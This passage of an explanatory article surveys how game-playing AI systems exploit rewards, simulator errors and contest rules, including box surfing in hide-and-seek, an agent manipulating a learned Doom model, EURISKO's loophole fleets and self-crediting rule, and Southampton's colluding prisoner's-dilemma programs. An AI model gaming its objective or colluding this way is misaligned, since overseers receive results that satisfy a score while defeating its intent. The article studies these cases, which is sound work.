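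Baker and colleagues could not have detected surfing from the reward, because a seeker earns the same point however it gets into the fort. They also recorded how far the agents moved the boxes, but this distance rose only slightly when surfing began. They present surfing as one of the stages showing that competition leads to tool use, but later list it among unwanted behaviours that came from small inaccuracies in the environment.

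### A learned copy of Doom

Running a game millions of times can be slow, so researchers sometimes train a neural network to imitate the game and let the agent practise in the imitation. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, did this with a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

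Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, $z_t$. A second network, the model, learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die, and it stored its memory of the game so far in a list of numbers $h_t$. The agent chose its action $a_t$ by multiplying both lists by a small table of weights:

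$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t]$$

An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 weights in $W_c$ so that the agent survived as long as possible in the model. The agent never played the actual Doom game during this training.

In early experiments, the agent learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some games, though Ha and Schmidhuber do not say how often. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. This is not possible in Doom. The model had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches, and training the agent to survive longer led it into those situations. The agent also received the model's hidden state, $h_t$, as an input, which is like reading the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictions.

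Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by adding randomness. The model assigns probabilities to many possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely one. If a movement prevents a fireball only in the most likely future, it will often fail at a high temperature, so the agent gains less from learning it. The table shows the average score of agents trained at different temperatures, first in the model and then over 100 games of Doom.

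| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures scored almost perfectly in the model but did no better in Doom than random actions, which score 210. At 0.10, the model's monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so it didn't need a trick to score well. At 1.15, the model was harder than Doom, and the agent did better in the real game than in training.

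The added randomness also makes the model less realistic. Fireballs take less predictable paths, and the agent sometimes dies for no apparent reason. Agents trained at a temperature of 1.30 scored about a third lower in Doom than those trained at 1.15, although their scores varied much less from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that with too much randomness the agent can't learn anything. They compared the temperatures by testing the agents in Doom itself. A designer who uses a model because the real environment is slow or expensive will want to do as little of this testing as possible.

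### Agents as game testers

Suppose an error shows up in one of every 10 million games of random play. A studio whose testers play 500,000 games has about a 5% chance of seeing it. Bowen Baker, who developed the hide-and-seek agents, told Inverse that they played nearly 500 million games in five days, with around 4,000 running at once. In that many games, the error would turn up about 50 times by chance alone. If it earns reward, training makes it more frequent until the agent produces it regularly. Human testers seldom try things that look pointless, such as shoving a ramp into a corner or hopping around a finished level.

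An agent trained to win will mostly overlook errors that don't help it win, such as a tree floating in the air. Developers have therefore largely rewarded testing agents for reaching as many different game states as possible, as *CA2* (2026) notes. Studios also combine methods. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the game company Electronic Arts used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space and kept scripted bots for other behaviour.

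Learning agents also tend to find the same exploit repeatedly. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26. Twenty training runs produced only two ways of scoring. They then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC. In its first use, the method found six exploits that human testers had also found.

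These six are weaknesses in an opponent rather than coding errors, but testers look for both. A person has to decide which of the goals the agent scores are exploits and which are good hockey. If a new search fails to find an old exploit, the developers cannot conclude that their repair worked, because two searches of the same game found partly different shots.

Language models can report something that looks wrong even if it doesn't affect a score. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) tested this at Riot Games with an unpublished role-playing game, so the models could not have read about it in training. They prepared 48 quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted defect, such as directions that don't match the task or an essential item that the player can destroy. Each model played all 96 versions without seeing the code and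 reported problems as it went. Another language model then checked the reports against the code and the list of planted defects.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted defects, and the weakest of the four models found 21. Astra also found 11 defects that nobody had planted. The checker rejected none of Astra's 67 reports and about one in nine of Argon's. In a separate test, playing through the whole main quest cost a median of 69 cents with a small model and nearly 14 dollars with Astra. A studio can afford to repeat the test often at these prices, but a model that plays each quest once is unlikely to hit an error that takes millions of games to appear. Other researchers plant bugs to see whether a language model will exploit them.

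### Are these only software faults?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem with an exploited bug is the designer's false assumption. A programmer can fix the bug by adding a missing check, and the real world has no simulator bugs, but designers can make false assumptions there too. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had been wrong about the simulator's physics. The designer of a system that directs traffic could similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Designers often don't state such assumptions because it never occurred to them that they might be wrong, and more complex tasks involve more of these assumptions.

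Hide-and-seek supports this reply. Surfing was possible because the designers had not considered the consequences of a rule about forces. After the researchers stopped the hiders from running away, the agents still found other loopholes, learning to surf and to push ramps through walls. The Q\*bert bug is weaker evidence because nobody has explained it, and it may be an ordinary programming mistake.

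The objection is partly right about simulators. An agent that relies on a simulator's errors loses its advantage when it leaves the simulator, as the Doom agents did, and a test in the real setting will show this. But agents can exploit unstated assumptions without a simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to configure a physical circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, and scored each design by its output. One design got a nearly perfect score by working as a radio receiver. It used the board's wiring as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell had assumed that the circuit would generate its own signal, but their scoring rule did not require it.

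## Draws, forfeits and tournament rules that can be turned to advantage

Every game needs rules about when play stops and who has won. A tournament adds rules about who may enter and what happens when a program fails. A player can exploit any of these rules even if the score measures the right thing and the code has no errors. The StarCraft agent did this when it flew its buildings out of reach to get ties instead of losses.

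### The Tetris pause

Tom Murphy's program for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game and never resuming it. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the method, which was meant to play many games without knowing anything about them. The program therefore ignores the screen and reads the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. It assumes that winning means some of these numbers go up.

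The program uses a short recording of Murphy playing to choose which bytes to track. A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., a player who finishes level 4 of world 1 moves to level 1 of world 2, so the level number falls even though the player has progressed. The program therefore compares lists of bytes the way a dictionary orders words, where later letters count only if the earlier ones are equal. In this ordering, (2, 1) is greater than (1, 4). The program collects many such lists and gives more weight to those that rose further between the start and end of the recording.

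The program chooses which buttons to press by running the game ahead in an emulator, which can save a position and return to it. It keeps 40 possible sequences of button presses, each up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) long. It tries the first ten frames of each, checks where all the sequences would lead from there, and commits to the ten frames with the best prospects.

In Tetris, the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Murphy's program did not complete a single row. He suspects this was because placing a piece immediately earns a few points, so dropping pieces anywhere counted as progress. The program paused the game when the next piece was about to end it.

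The program takes its button presses from a recording of Murphy's own, and pause was among them because he had pressed it to get through the menus. By that point, any sequence that let the next piece fall would have ended the game. Pausing kept the numbers in memory where they were, and some may have kept rising. Murphy thinks this happened in another game, Bubble Bobble, where the memory still counts through the music during a pause. The objective did not penalize wasted time, so ten frames later pausing was again the best choice.

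Murphy was reluctant to take away the pause button because pausing had helped in Bubble Bobble. With the player on its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames while it threw out bad input sequences and tried new ones. It then found a good one, resumed, and killed three monsters. Without the button, the program would have lost at Tetris a moment later and still been unable to complete a row.

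The value of a draw also depends on the game. In The Karate Kid, Murphy's program knocked out the final opponent at the same moment its own fighter went down. The game awards ties to the computer-controlled opponent, so the program lost.

### A crash that counts as a loss

The five-in-a-row player described by Lehman and colleagues made its rivals crash by playing a very distant move. This tactic also depended on a rule of the contest, since crashing an opponent helps only if the crash counts as a loss.

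If a rival program stores the board as a square grid large enough to include every piece, a piece a million squares away both across and up would require a grid of a trillion cells. At one byte per cell, that is a terabyte, far more memory than a student's computer had in 1997. A program that stores only a list of the occupied squares would need one more entry for the same move.

If the organisers of such a contest stopped counting crashes as losses, a program in a losing position could crash on purpose to get a rematch. They could instead require each move to be within, say, ten squares of an existing piece. Reaching a distant square would then take many moves, and the opponent needs only five to win. A program could still create positions that are slow to analyse, which could hurt a rival if there is a time limit.

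### EURISKO's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the program EURISKO to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. In July 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game about fleets of spaceships. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Players had to decide about 50 features for each ship, such as its armour, engines and guns. Lenat (1983) writes in *EURISKO* that fleet design decided most battles and tactics hardly mattered. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships would be best, and most players brought something similar.

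Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet. EURISKO altered the fleet, threw out illegal designs and simulated battles, which took 2 to 30 minutes each. After a battle it compared the two fleets and proposed general rules that would favour the winner's design. It checked these rules against earlier battles and, if several survived, built new fleets to test them against one another. Over time, the fleets had more ships, which were smaller and more heavily armoured. EURISKO also found a broader rule, that the best value for a feature is usually close to an extreme but not quite there.

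EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured and carried many small missile weapons. In a typical battle against 20 enemy ships, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After the second exchange, EURISKO had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11. After two more, EURISKO had 46 and the enemy had 1. Each enemy gun could destroy a large ship in one shot, but that removed only about one hundredth of EURISKO's fleet.

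Part of EURISKO's design exploited the rule for crew losses. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Another discovery came from a simulated battle in which one side's only remaining ship was a lifeboat, so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO then added such a ship to its fleet, along with a special ship for destroying any that an opponent might bring. The rules allowed players to withdraw damaged ships and repair them while others held the front line. If EURISKO's fleet was losing, the tiny ship could stay in front until the rest were ready to fight again, and the fleet could repeat this indefinitely. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations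 and surrendered without firing a shot.

The organisers banned repairs for 1982, which made the tiny ship almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Most of the first fleet's designs were now illegal or useless, but the rule about near-extremes still applied. EURISKO produced a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat said the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

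Lenat writes that the program found loopholes in the game and little that would help design a real navy. But he had wanted to win the tournament, so for him this was a success. The organisers had expected more conventional fleets. Human players could find at least some of the same weaknesses, since the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet.

### How much of the story is EURISKO's

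Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and he thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the importance of some and corrected mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of time. After each night's run, he removed the rules he considered wrong and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. EURISKO needed this supervision. Johnson describes a run in which one rule kept gaining value although it did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator, so it received credit for other rules' work.

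Nearly all of this comes from Lenat, because Johnson relied on his paper and on an interview with him. The 1981 fleet, which Traveller players still discuss, has separate support. A forum post by collins355, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, lists 96 ships, 75 of them in a single class of armoured missile ship. At the listed price of about 13 billion credits each, these 75 would take about 977 billion of the trillion-credit budget.

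The second win is harder to check. About 35 years later, a player signing as Pete asked other Traveller fans for the 1982 fleet because he had found only the 1981 one. He had also read conflicting accounts of whether the tournaments used special rules. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) suggests that the story is drifting into legend. The 1981 fleet looks well documented, but Lenat is still the main source for the 1982 win and for how credit should be divided.

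### Southampton's team of prisoners

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments for this game around 1980. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, won both.

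In 2004, researchers held the contest again with two changes. Some moves could go wrong at random, and one person could enter several programs. A team from the University of Southampton entered many programs that worked together, using a method that Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began a game with a fixed series of cooperations and defections that served as a password. If an ordinary member of the team recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. Ordinary members always defected against programs from outside the team.

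Suppose a game lasts 200 rounds and the password takes 7. In the remaining 193 rounds, the leader gets 5 points a round from a helper, or 965 in total, while the helper gets nothing. If both had cooperated, each would have earned 3 points a round, or 579. The leader therefore gains 386 points and the helper loses 579. The pair's total falls by 193, but a tournament that ranks each program separately doesn't count that total. The helper also holds back the leader's rivals by always defecting against them. A rival can then get at most 1 point a round, or 193 over the same period, which is 772 fewer than the leader gets from the helper.

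Random errors make the password less reliable. If each move goes wrong with probability $\gamma$, two programs both complete a password of $L$ moves correctly with probability

$$P = (1-\gamma)^{2L}$$

If one move in ten is wrong, two programs with a seven-move password have only a 23% chance of recognising each other. A shorter password is less likely to be spoiled by an error, but unrelated programs are more likely to play it by accident. The Southampton team used an error-correcting code, which adds redundant moves so that a program can recognise the password even if one of the seven moves is wrong. This raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. In 2005 the team raised it to 89% with a 15-move code that could correct three errors.

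Southampton entered 112 programs in 2004, in four teams of 28, although a news story reposted as *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the number as 60. The higher figure agrees with *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two rival entrants, Slany and Kienreich, counted just over half of the 223 programs as Southampton's. In the league without random errors, Southampton took the first three places. Its best program scored 117,057 points, compared with 100,611 for the best program from anyone else.

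The rules allowed this because the organisers had invited multiple entries and said that programs could cooperate. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly described the programs as colluding. People disagreed about whether Southampton had found a better strategy. In a comment on Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), John Quiggin questioned whether the team had won. *Tit for Tat*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argued that the average Southampton program did worse than tit-for-tat and that the team had only exploited a winner-take-all contest.

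That argument is sound when moves never go wrong, since every sacrifice lowers the team's total, but it is weaker when errors occur. Rogers and colleagues tested a team of five against 18 other programs, with one error in ten moves. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round and the whole team 2.35, while the best outsider averaged 2.22. Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. Teammates that have recognised each other keep cooperating after such accidents, and in these tests the helpers gained more from this than they gave up to their leader.

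### What organisers can do

Changing a rule removes a known exploit, but a program that can search the new rules may find another, as EURISKO did in 1982. Keeping out a successful entrant leaves the same weaknesses in the rules for other players to use.

A time limit would end both the paused Tetris game and the endless repairs in Traveller, but someone must still decide how to score an unfinished game. If the score stands, a player can still protect it by pausing. If the game counts as a draw, the losing side has a reason to stall. Awarding the game to one side, as The Karate Kid does with ties, gives that side a reason to stall.

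In 2004 the organisers of the prisoner's dilemma contest rejected most of the more than 11,000 programs submitted by Slany and Kienreich, who estimated that even 100 extra helpers would have put them ahead of Southampton. In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Southampton still won the league with random errors, by 5%, and Slany and Kienreich won the league without errors, where programs from three different teams finished in the top four. Many more researchers entered teams that year. The limit made the teams more equal in size, but an entrant without a team was still at a disadvantage.

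Entrants can also get round a limit by using false names. Slany and Kienreich submitted some of their programs as Constantin Ionescu, an invented student from Romania, and put spelling mistakes in his email to make it look genuine. The organisers apparently never noticed, and one of the programs came fifth in 2005.

The 2005 contest also had a league with one program per entrant. Slany and Kienreich finished second there and suspected the winner of having secret helpers, because two low-scoring programs kept cooperating with it while it defected. But the same two programs also cooperated with the second-place entry, which had no arrangement with them, so Slany and Kienreich concluded that the pattern had probably arisen by chance.

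They also proved that no general method can detect collusion from the programs' code. For any program M, someone could write an entry that first runs M and starts exploiting its partner only if M finishes. A method that could always tell whether the entry will exploit its partner could also tell whether M finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no method can do this for every program. The result matters less in a real contest, where organisers can limit the time for each move and watch what the programs do, although they would still have to judge whether the behaviour was planned.

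Another research group proposed eliminating weak programs during the tournament, so that the helpers would drop out and leave their leader without support. This worked moderately well without random errors, but with errors the helpers score too well to drop out early. Rogers and colleagues found that a team of five won 96% of ordinary tournaments, and 100% of those that repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total so far. Removing the lowest scorer of the latest round cut the team's win rate to 55%, but the next best strategy won only 20%.

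Ranking teams by their average score would make the sacrifice pointless in a contest without errors, because a leader and a helper together earn 5 points a round when they could earn 6. Helpers could still improve their team's rank by defecting against outsiders to lower the outsiders' scores. The organisers would also have to know which programs belong together, and an entrant could register the helpers as a separate team under the name of an invented student.

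## Early attacks that defeat scripted opponents in strategy games

A rush is a very early attack for which the attacker gives up long-term growth. Rushes are legal in StarCraft, and a player who sees one coming can usually stop it, but programs often can't. Between 2015 and 2017, a bot known mainly for a single rush finished first or second in five of the six StarCraft contests held by AIIDE and CIG, two academic conferences on games and AI. Its opponents followed scripts, many of which had no adequate answer to a very early attack, so the bot didn't need a faulty score, a bug in the game or a loophole in the tournament rules.

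### The four-drone rush

StarCraft has three factions: the human Terrans, the Protoss, whose units are expensive but strong, and the Zerg, whose units are cheap and weak. Each side starts with four workers and 50 minerals, the game's main resource. A worker brings in roughly one mineral a second, so players normally spend their first minerals on more workers. In the four-drone rush, the Zerg player buys no extra workers (drones) and saves for a spawning pool, a building that costs 200 minerals and lets the Zerg produce small, fast fighters called zerglings.

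The table compares the rush with an ordinary Protoss opening. The times are approximate, in minutes and seconds at the speed people usually play.

| Time | Zerg attacker | Protoss defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Saves its minerals | Buys a fifth worker and keeps buying |
| 0:40 | Turns one drone into a spawning pool | Has 7 workers |
| 1:20 | Waits with three drones | Has about 10 workers, starts a building that trains soldiers |
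| 1:30 | Pool is ready, buys six zerglings | Waits for the building |
| 1:50 | Zerglings hatch and set off | Building is nearly ready |
| 2:15 | Zerglings arrive | Has about 12 workers, first soldier is a few seconds away |

The pool takes about 50 seconds to grow, and in that time the three remaining drones collect about 150 minerals, enough for three pairs of zerglings at 50 minerals a pair. Each pair hatches from one larva, and a Zerg base holds three larvae at a time, so all three pairs can hatch together.

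When the zerglings arrive, the attacker has about three workers and the defender about twelve. If the attack does no damage, the defender earns about 540 more minerals a minute than the attacker, enough for five Protoss soldiers. The attacker therefore has to win at once or kill many workers.

The defender first has to discover the attack. A worker sent straight to the Zerg base at 0:50 arrives at about 1:20 and sees a nearly finished pool and only three drones, which leaves the defender nearly a minute to prepare. On a map with four starting positions, the scout may search two empty ones first and arrive after the zerglings have hatched.

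The defender then has to use workers to fight until the first soldier is ready. Twelve Protoss workers have more than twice the total health of six zerglings, so they should in theory win if they all fight together, but the zerglings kill them individually if they respond one at a time. The workers also have to go back to mining as soon as the danger is over.

Stopping an early rush is not hard for a good player. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016) reports that after the 2015 CIG contest, one of the contest's organisers, a former StarCraft II professional, played most of the entrants and easily stopped the winner's four-drone rush. The paper adds that the bot had no way to recover once the attack had failed.

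### Why scripts lose to it

Most bots choose one of several prepared strategies at the start of a match and follow it to the end, according to Čertický, Churchill and colleagues in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*. A bot that has started a slow, economic opening may well see the enemy's spawning pool, but that doesn't help if its script keeps building the economy. Some early bots had no code for fighting with workers, so a single enemy scout could kill all of their workers.

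A programmer can add a rule that sends workers to fight, but the bot must apply it at the right moment. In 2017 the bot PurpleWave mistook a slower Zerg opening for the four-drone rush and took most of its workers off mining, according to its author's comment on Scott (2017), *CIG 2017 crosstable*. Another bot, UAlbertaBot, used to send all its workers after any enemy scout that arrived early, and it lost several games because nobody was mining, according to one of its developers in Churchill (2016), *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*.

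A rule against rushes can create a weakness, since an opponent may be able to trigger it with one cheap unit. Čertický and colleagues describe a human player who ran a single zergling past a bot's army and led the army around the map until his own forces were ready. The bot may have correctly calculated each time that it could beat one zergling, but it had no way to detect that the chase was pointless.

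### The cannon rush

The Protoss can rush with buildings. Their photon cannon is a fixed gun that works only near a pylon, a small building that supplies power. In a cannon rush, a worker sneaks into or near the enemy base, puts up a pylon and builds cannons beside it. The attacker spends 500 minerals before any cannon can shoot: 100 for a first pylon at home, 150 for the building that makes cannons available, 100 for the pylon near the enemy and 150 for the first cannon. Each cannon takes about half a minute to build.

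During that time the defender can kill the worker or destroy the pylon. A bot that treats an enemy worker in its base as a harmless scout will do neither. Once two or three cannons are working, the attacker can build more under their protection, each a little further forward.

The bot AIUR gained a cannon rush in 2012, and according to Churchill this improved its results because other bots were not prepared for it. AIUR came second in that year's AIIDE contest. The attack depends on finding the enemy early, so it works better on small maps. In the 2018 contest, AIUR's cannon rush won 27% of 221 games on maps with two starting positions and 18% of 137 games on maps with four.

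### Rushes in the contests, 2010 to 2015

The first full StarCraft contest for programs took place at AIIDE in 2010, and a team from the University of California, Berkeley won it with a Zerg bot called Overmind. Overmind gathered resources behind a small defence, then harassed the enemy with flying units called mutalisks. It did not enter in 2011. According to Churchill, who has organised the AIIDE contest since that year, the team said rushes by all three factions easily beat Overmind. The team also didn't want to publish its source code, which the new rules required.

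The 2010 contest was a knockout of about 60 games, so a bot with a serious weakness could win if it never met an opponent that could exploit it. From 2011 every bot played every other bot many times, starting with 30 games per pair in the first year. That year UAlbertaBot, now playing Protoss, came second with an early attack by zealots, the basic Protoss soldiers. It won 29 of 30 games against AIUR but only 4 of 30 against the winner, Skynet, which had a good early defence. AIUR won 19 of 30 against Skynet.

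In 2013 UAlbertaBot won the contest, using its zealot rush against every opponent except Skynet, which it attacked early with a different unit. Other developers then wrote strategies to beat it. The 2014 winner, IceBot, had a solid early defence.

In 2015, a software engineer named Chris Coxe entered ZZZKBot, which had one strategy, the four-drone rush. It won the CIG contest, with victories in 81% of its games. Farooq and colleagues call it a purely scripted program "with no AI involved". They attribute its success largely to surprise, and nobody had entered a Zerg bot at CIG in the previous three years. A few months later, ZZZKBot came second at AIIDE with a win rate of 87.8%, less than one percentage point behind the winner.

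Many bots lost twenty times in a row to the same trick because they didn't change how they played between games, whereas a person would probably have adapted. In a large round-robin contest, a rush therefore wins each time it meets an opponent without the right defence.

### Choosing a strategy from earlier results

From 2012, the AIIDE organisers let bots save files between games, so bots could adapt to opponents they had already played. After each round, the tournament software copied what a bot had written into a folder it could read in the next round. A bot could then record which of its strategies had beaten which opponent.

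AIUR chose among six strategies: the cannon rush, a rush with nearly invisible soldiers called dark templar, an early attack by four zealots from a transport, an early second base, a strong mid-game army, and a safe defence. Farooq and colleagues describe its method as epsilon-greedy, meaning that it picks a strategy at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the one that has worked best so far. AIUR kept separate records for each opponent and for maps with two, three and four starting positions. Its win rate rose from 50% at the start of the 2013 AIIDE contest to 58.5% at the end.

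UAlbertaBot used a formula called UCB1 in 2012. For each strategy $i$ it computes

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

and plays the strategy with the highest value. Here $w_i$ is the number of wins with the strategy, $n_i$ the number of games in which the bot has used it and $N$ the number of games against this opponent. The first term favours strategies that have won. The second favours strategies that the bot has seldom tried, since a few losses may be bad luck.

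Suppose a bot has played 40 games against one opponent. Its rush has won 18 of 30 games, and two other strategies have each lost all 5 of theirs. Adding an exploration bonus to each win rate gives the rush 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and each of the others 0 + 1.21 = 1.21, so the bot will next play a strategy that has never won. This kind of exploration hurt UAlbertaBot's results because two of its three strategies were poorly implemented. Its win rate rose from 60% to 68.6% as it learned to avoid them, but it finished third. Churchill calculates that it would have come second by playing the zealot rush every time.

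The records also show which defence an opponent lacks. At AIIDE in 2018, AIUR was four years out of date and won only 31% of its games. Against CSE, which finished third, its cannon rush won 11% of 45 games, and its five other strategies won none of 57. Against BlueBlueSky, which finished fourth, the cannon rush won 43% of 51 games, and the others won none of 50. AIUR was evidently much weaker than both opponents, and it won only when they failed to stop the cannon rush.

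AIUR may have missed some wins as well. On maps with four starting positions, it tried the cannon rush against CSE only five times and lost every time. Even with an 11% chance of winning each game, it would have lost all five more than half the time. Finding a rare weakness in an opponent requires repeating an attack that usually fails.

Learning also helps the defender. AIUR lost all 30 games in which it used its five other strategies against ZZZKBot, so it settled on the safe defence, which won 15% of 73 games. CherryPi, a Zerg bot from Facebook's AI researchers, lost 3–0 to KillerBot in the knockout stage of the 2017–18 Student StarCraft AI Tournament, which is also open to non-students, but beat it 4–2 in the final. Čertický and colleagues credit CherryPi's experience from its earlier games against KillerBot.

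### A forecast that rushes would stop working

In January 2017, Martin Rooijackers, whose bot LetaBot had won many games by rushing, predicted that rushes would stop working against almost all the top bots once their developers had fixed a few remaining weaknesses. He expected bots that could only rush to drop out of the top places. He said LetaBot could already stop zergling rushes more than half the time.

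ZZZKBot won the CIG contest in August of that year. It beat LetaBot in 53% of their games.

The size of this win is uncertain. Čertický and colleagues, some of whom organised the contests, list 1,628 wins in 1,984 games (82%) in a table labelled as the final stage. But they also write that the 2017 contest had no separate final and ran for 125 rounds, so each of the 20 bots would have played 2,375 games. Digital Trends (2017) gives 1,790 wins in 2,374 games (75%), and Scott also got 75% when he recounted the results from the game log. The lower figure is probably right for the whole contest, though ZZZKBot came first by either count.

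In the log, ZZZKBot won 52%, 37% and 53% of its games against tscmoo, PurpleWave and LetaBot, which took the next three places. It won between 82% and 94% against each of the bottom nine. If the tournament had included only the top four, with each pair playing equally often, tscmoo would have won 73% of its games and ZZZKBot 47%. ZZZKBot also won some games against weaker bots because they failed to start.

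In 2016 the CIG organisers divided the contest into two stages so that a bot could not finish first just by exploiting weak entrants. They returned to one stage in 2017 because entrants hadn't changed their strategies and the results had hardly changed. Conversely, in the 2015 AIIDE contest UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against every other bot but finished fourth, because it beat some of the weak ones only two-thirds of the time.

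ZZZKBot also won the 2017 AIIDE contest, with 2,465 wins in 2,966 games, but by then it was a somewhat different program. Coxe explains in *ZZZKBot Survey*, his written answers for the organisers, that the CIG version recorded its results but didn't use them, while the AIIDE version used them to choose its strategy settings. The AIIDE version now had four early attacks, all from a single base. Iron, a bot that didn't learn, led for most of the contest until ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which both learned, overtook it around round 85 of 110.

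The forecast was therefore wrong for 2017 but did better afterwards. In 2018 ZZZKBot came seventh at CIG and tenth at AIIDE. Hand-written programs in general could still win, as the title of MIT Technology Review's *An old-fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* shows. In 2019 Locutus won the AIIDE contest with 90.2% of its games, just ahead of PurpleWave with 88.9%, and ZZZKBot was not in the top five.

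The organisers' slides, AIIDE (2019), contain another sign of change. In 2017 the top ten bots formed a circle in which each beat the next, a pattern that arises when rushes beat greedy openings, greedy openings beat defensive ones and defensive ones beat rushes. In 2019 the organisers found no real circle. In a contest from the early 2020s, the bot Stardust won 1,291 of 1,350 games, which lasted nearly 12 minutes on average, much longer than a four-drone rush usually takes to succeed or fail.

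In *AIIDE 2023*, BananaBrain finished first with 84.5%, Stardust second with 83.4%, and PurpleWave a distant third. AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* announces an eighteenth contest for 2026, but no results appear to have been published yet.

Rooijackers seems to have been right about bots that can only rush, though about a year too early. His claim that rushes would stop working against the top bots was too strong, because a cannon rush from 2012 could still win 43% of its games against a bot that finished fourth in 2018. Rushes are also unlikely to disappear for good, because early defences use up minerals. If nobody rushed, a bot could skip those defences and grow faster, and rushing would then work again. Rooijackers accepted this point when a reader raised it, and still expected rushes to have some use against greedy openings.

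### Agents that learned to rush

Coxe and Rooijackers chose their rushes by hand, but a learning agent can arrive at the same attack by itself. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) give an example from the Chinese company Tencent in *TSTARBOTS*. They built two StarCraft II agents, TStarBot1, which learned by trial and error, and TStarBot2, which followed hand-written rules. They tested both on a single map, with Zerg on both sides.

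TStarBot1 was rewarded only for the result of the match, like DeepMind's early agents, which never won a game. Sun and colleagues made the problem easier by giving their agent 165 ready-made actions, such as "build a spawning pool" or "attack this zone with the units in that one", and hand-written code handled the details of each action. This reduced a match to between 300 and 1,200 decisions. Even an agent that chose among these actions at random scored 13% against the easiest built-in opponent, with ties counting as half a win, so the learning agent had some successes to learn from.

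TStarBot1 trained against a mixture of the game's built-in opponents for one to two days on 3,840 processors. At the hardest of the ten difficulty levels, the built-in opponent cheats by collecting resources faster. The better version of TStarBot1 scored 81% against this level and at least 90% against each of the others. Its attack timings sometimes resembled a rush and sometimes a plan to build up the economy first.

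TStarBot2 did better on this test, winning 90% of its games against the hardest level. But TStarBot1 won every informal game between the two agents. It tended to rush with zerglings, and TStarBot2 had no strategy against that. TStarBot2's scouts could spot enemy zerglings gathering, and one of its plans included defensive towers, but Sun and colleagues had not written rules that connected the sighting to a suitable response.

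TStarBot2 scored higher than TStarBot1 against the built-in opponents, but TStarBot1 was overwhelmingly stronger when the two played each other. They performed similarly against people of moderate to good standard, with TStarBot1 winning 2 of 11 games and TStarBot2 winning 2 of 9. TStarBot1 lost consistently once a person noticed that it tended to rush. These were informal tests with few games, so the exact numbers mean little, but one would expect an agent with one good trick to lose consistently once people recognised the trick.

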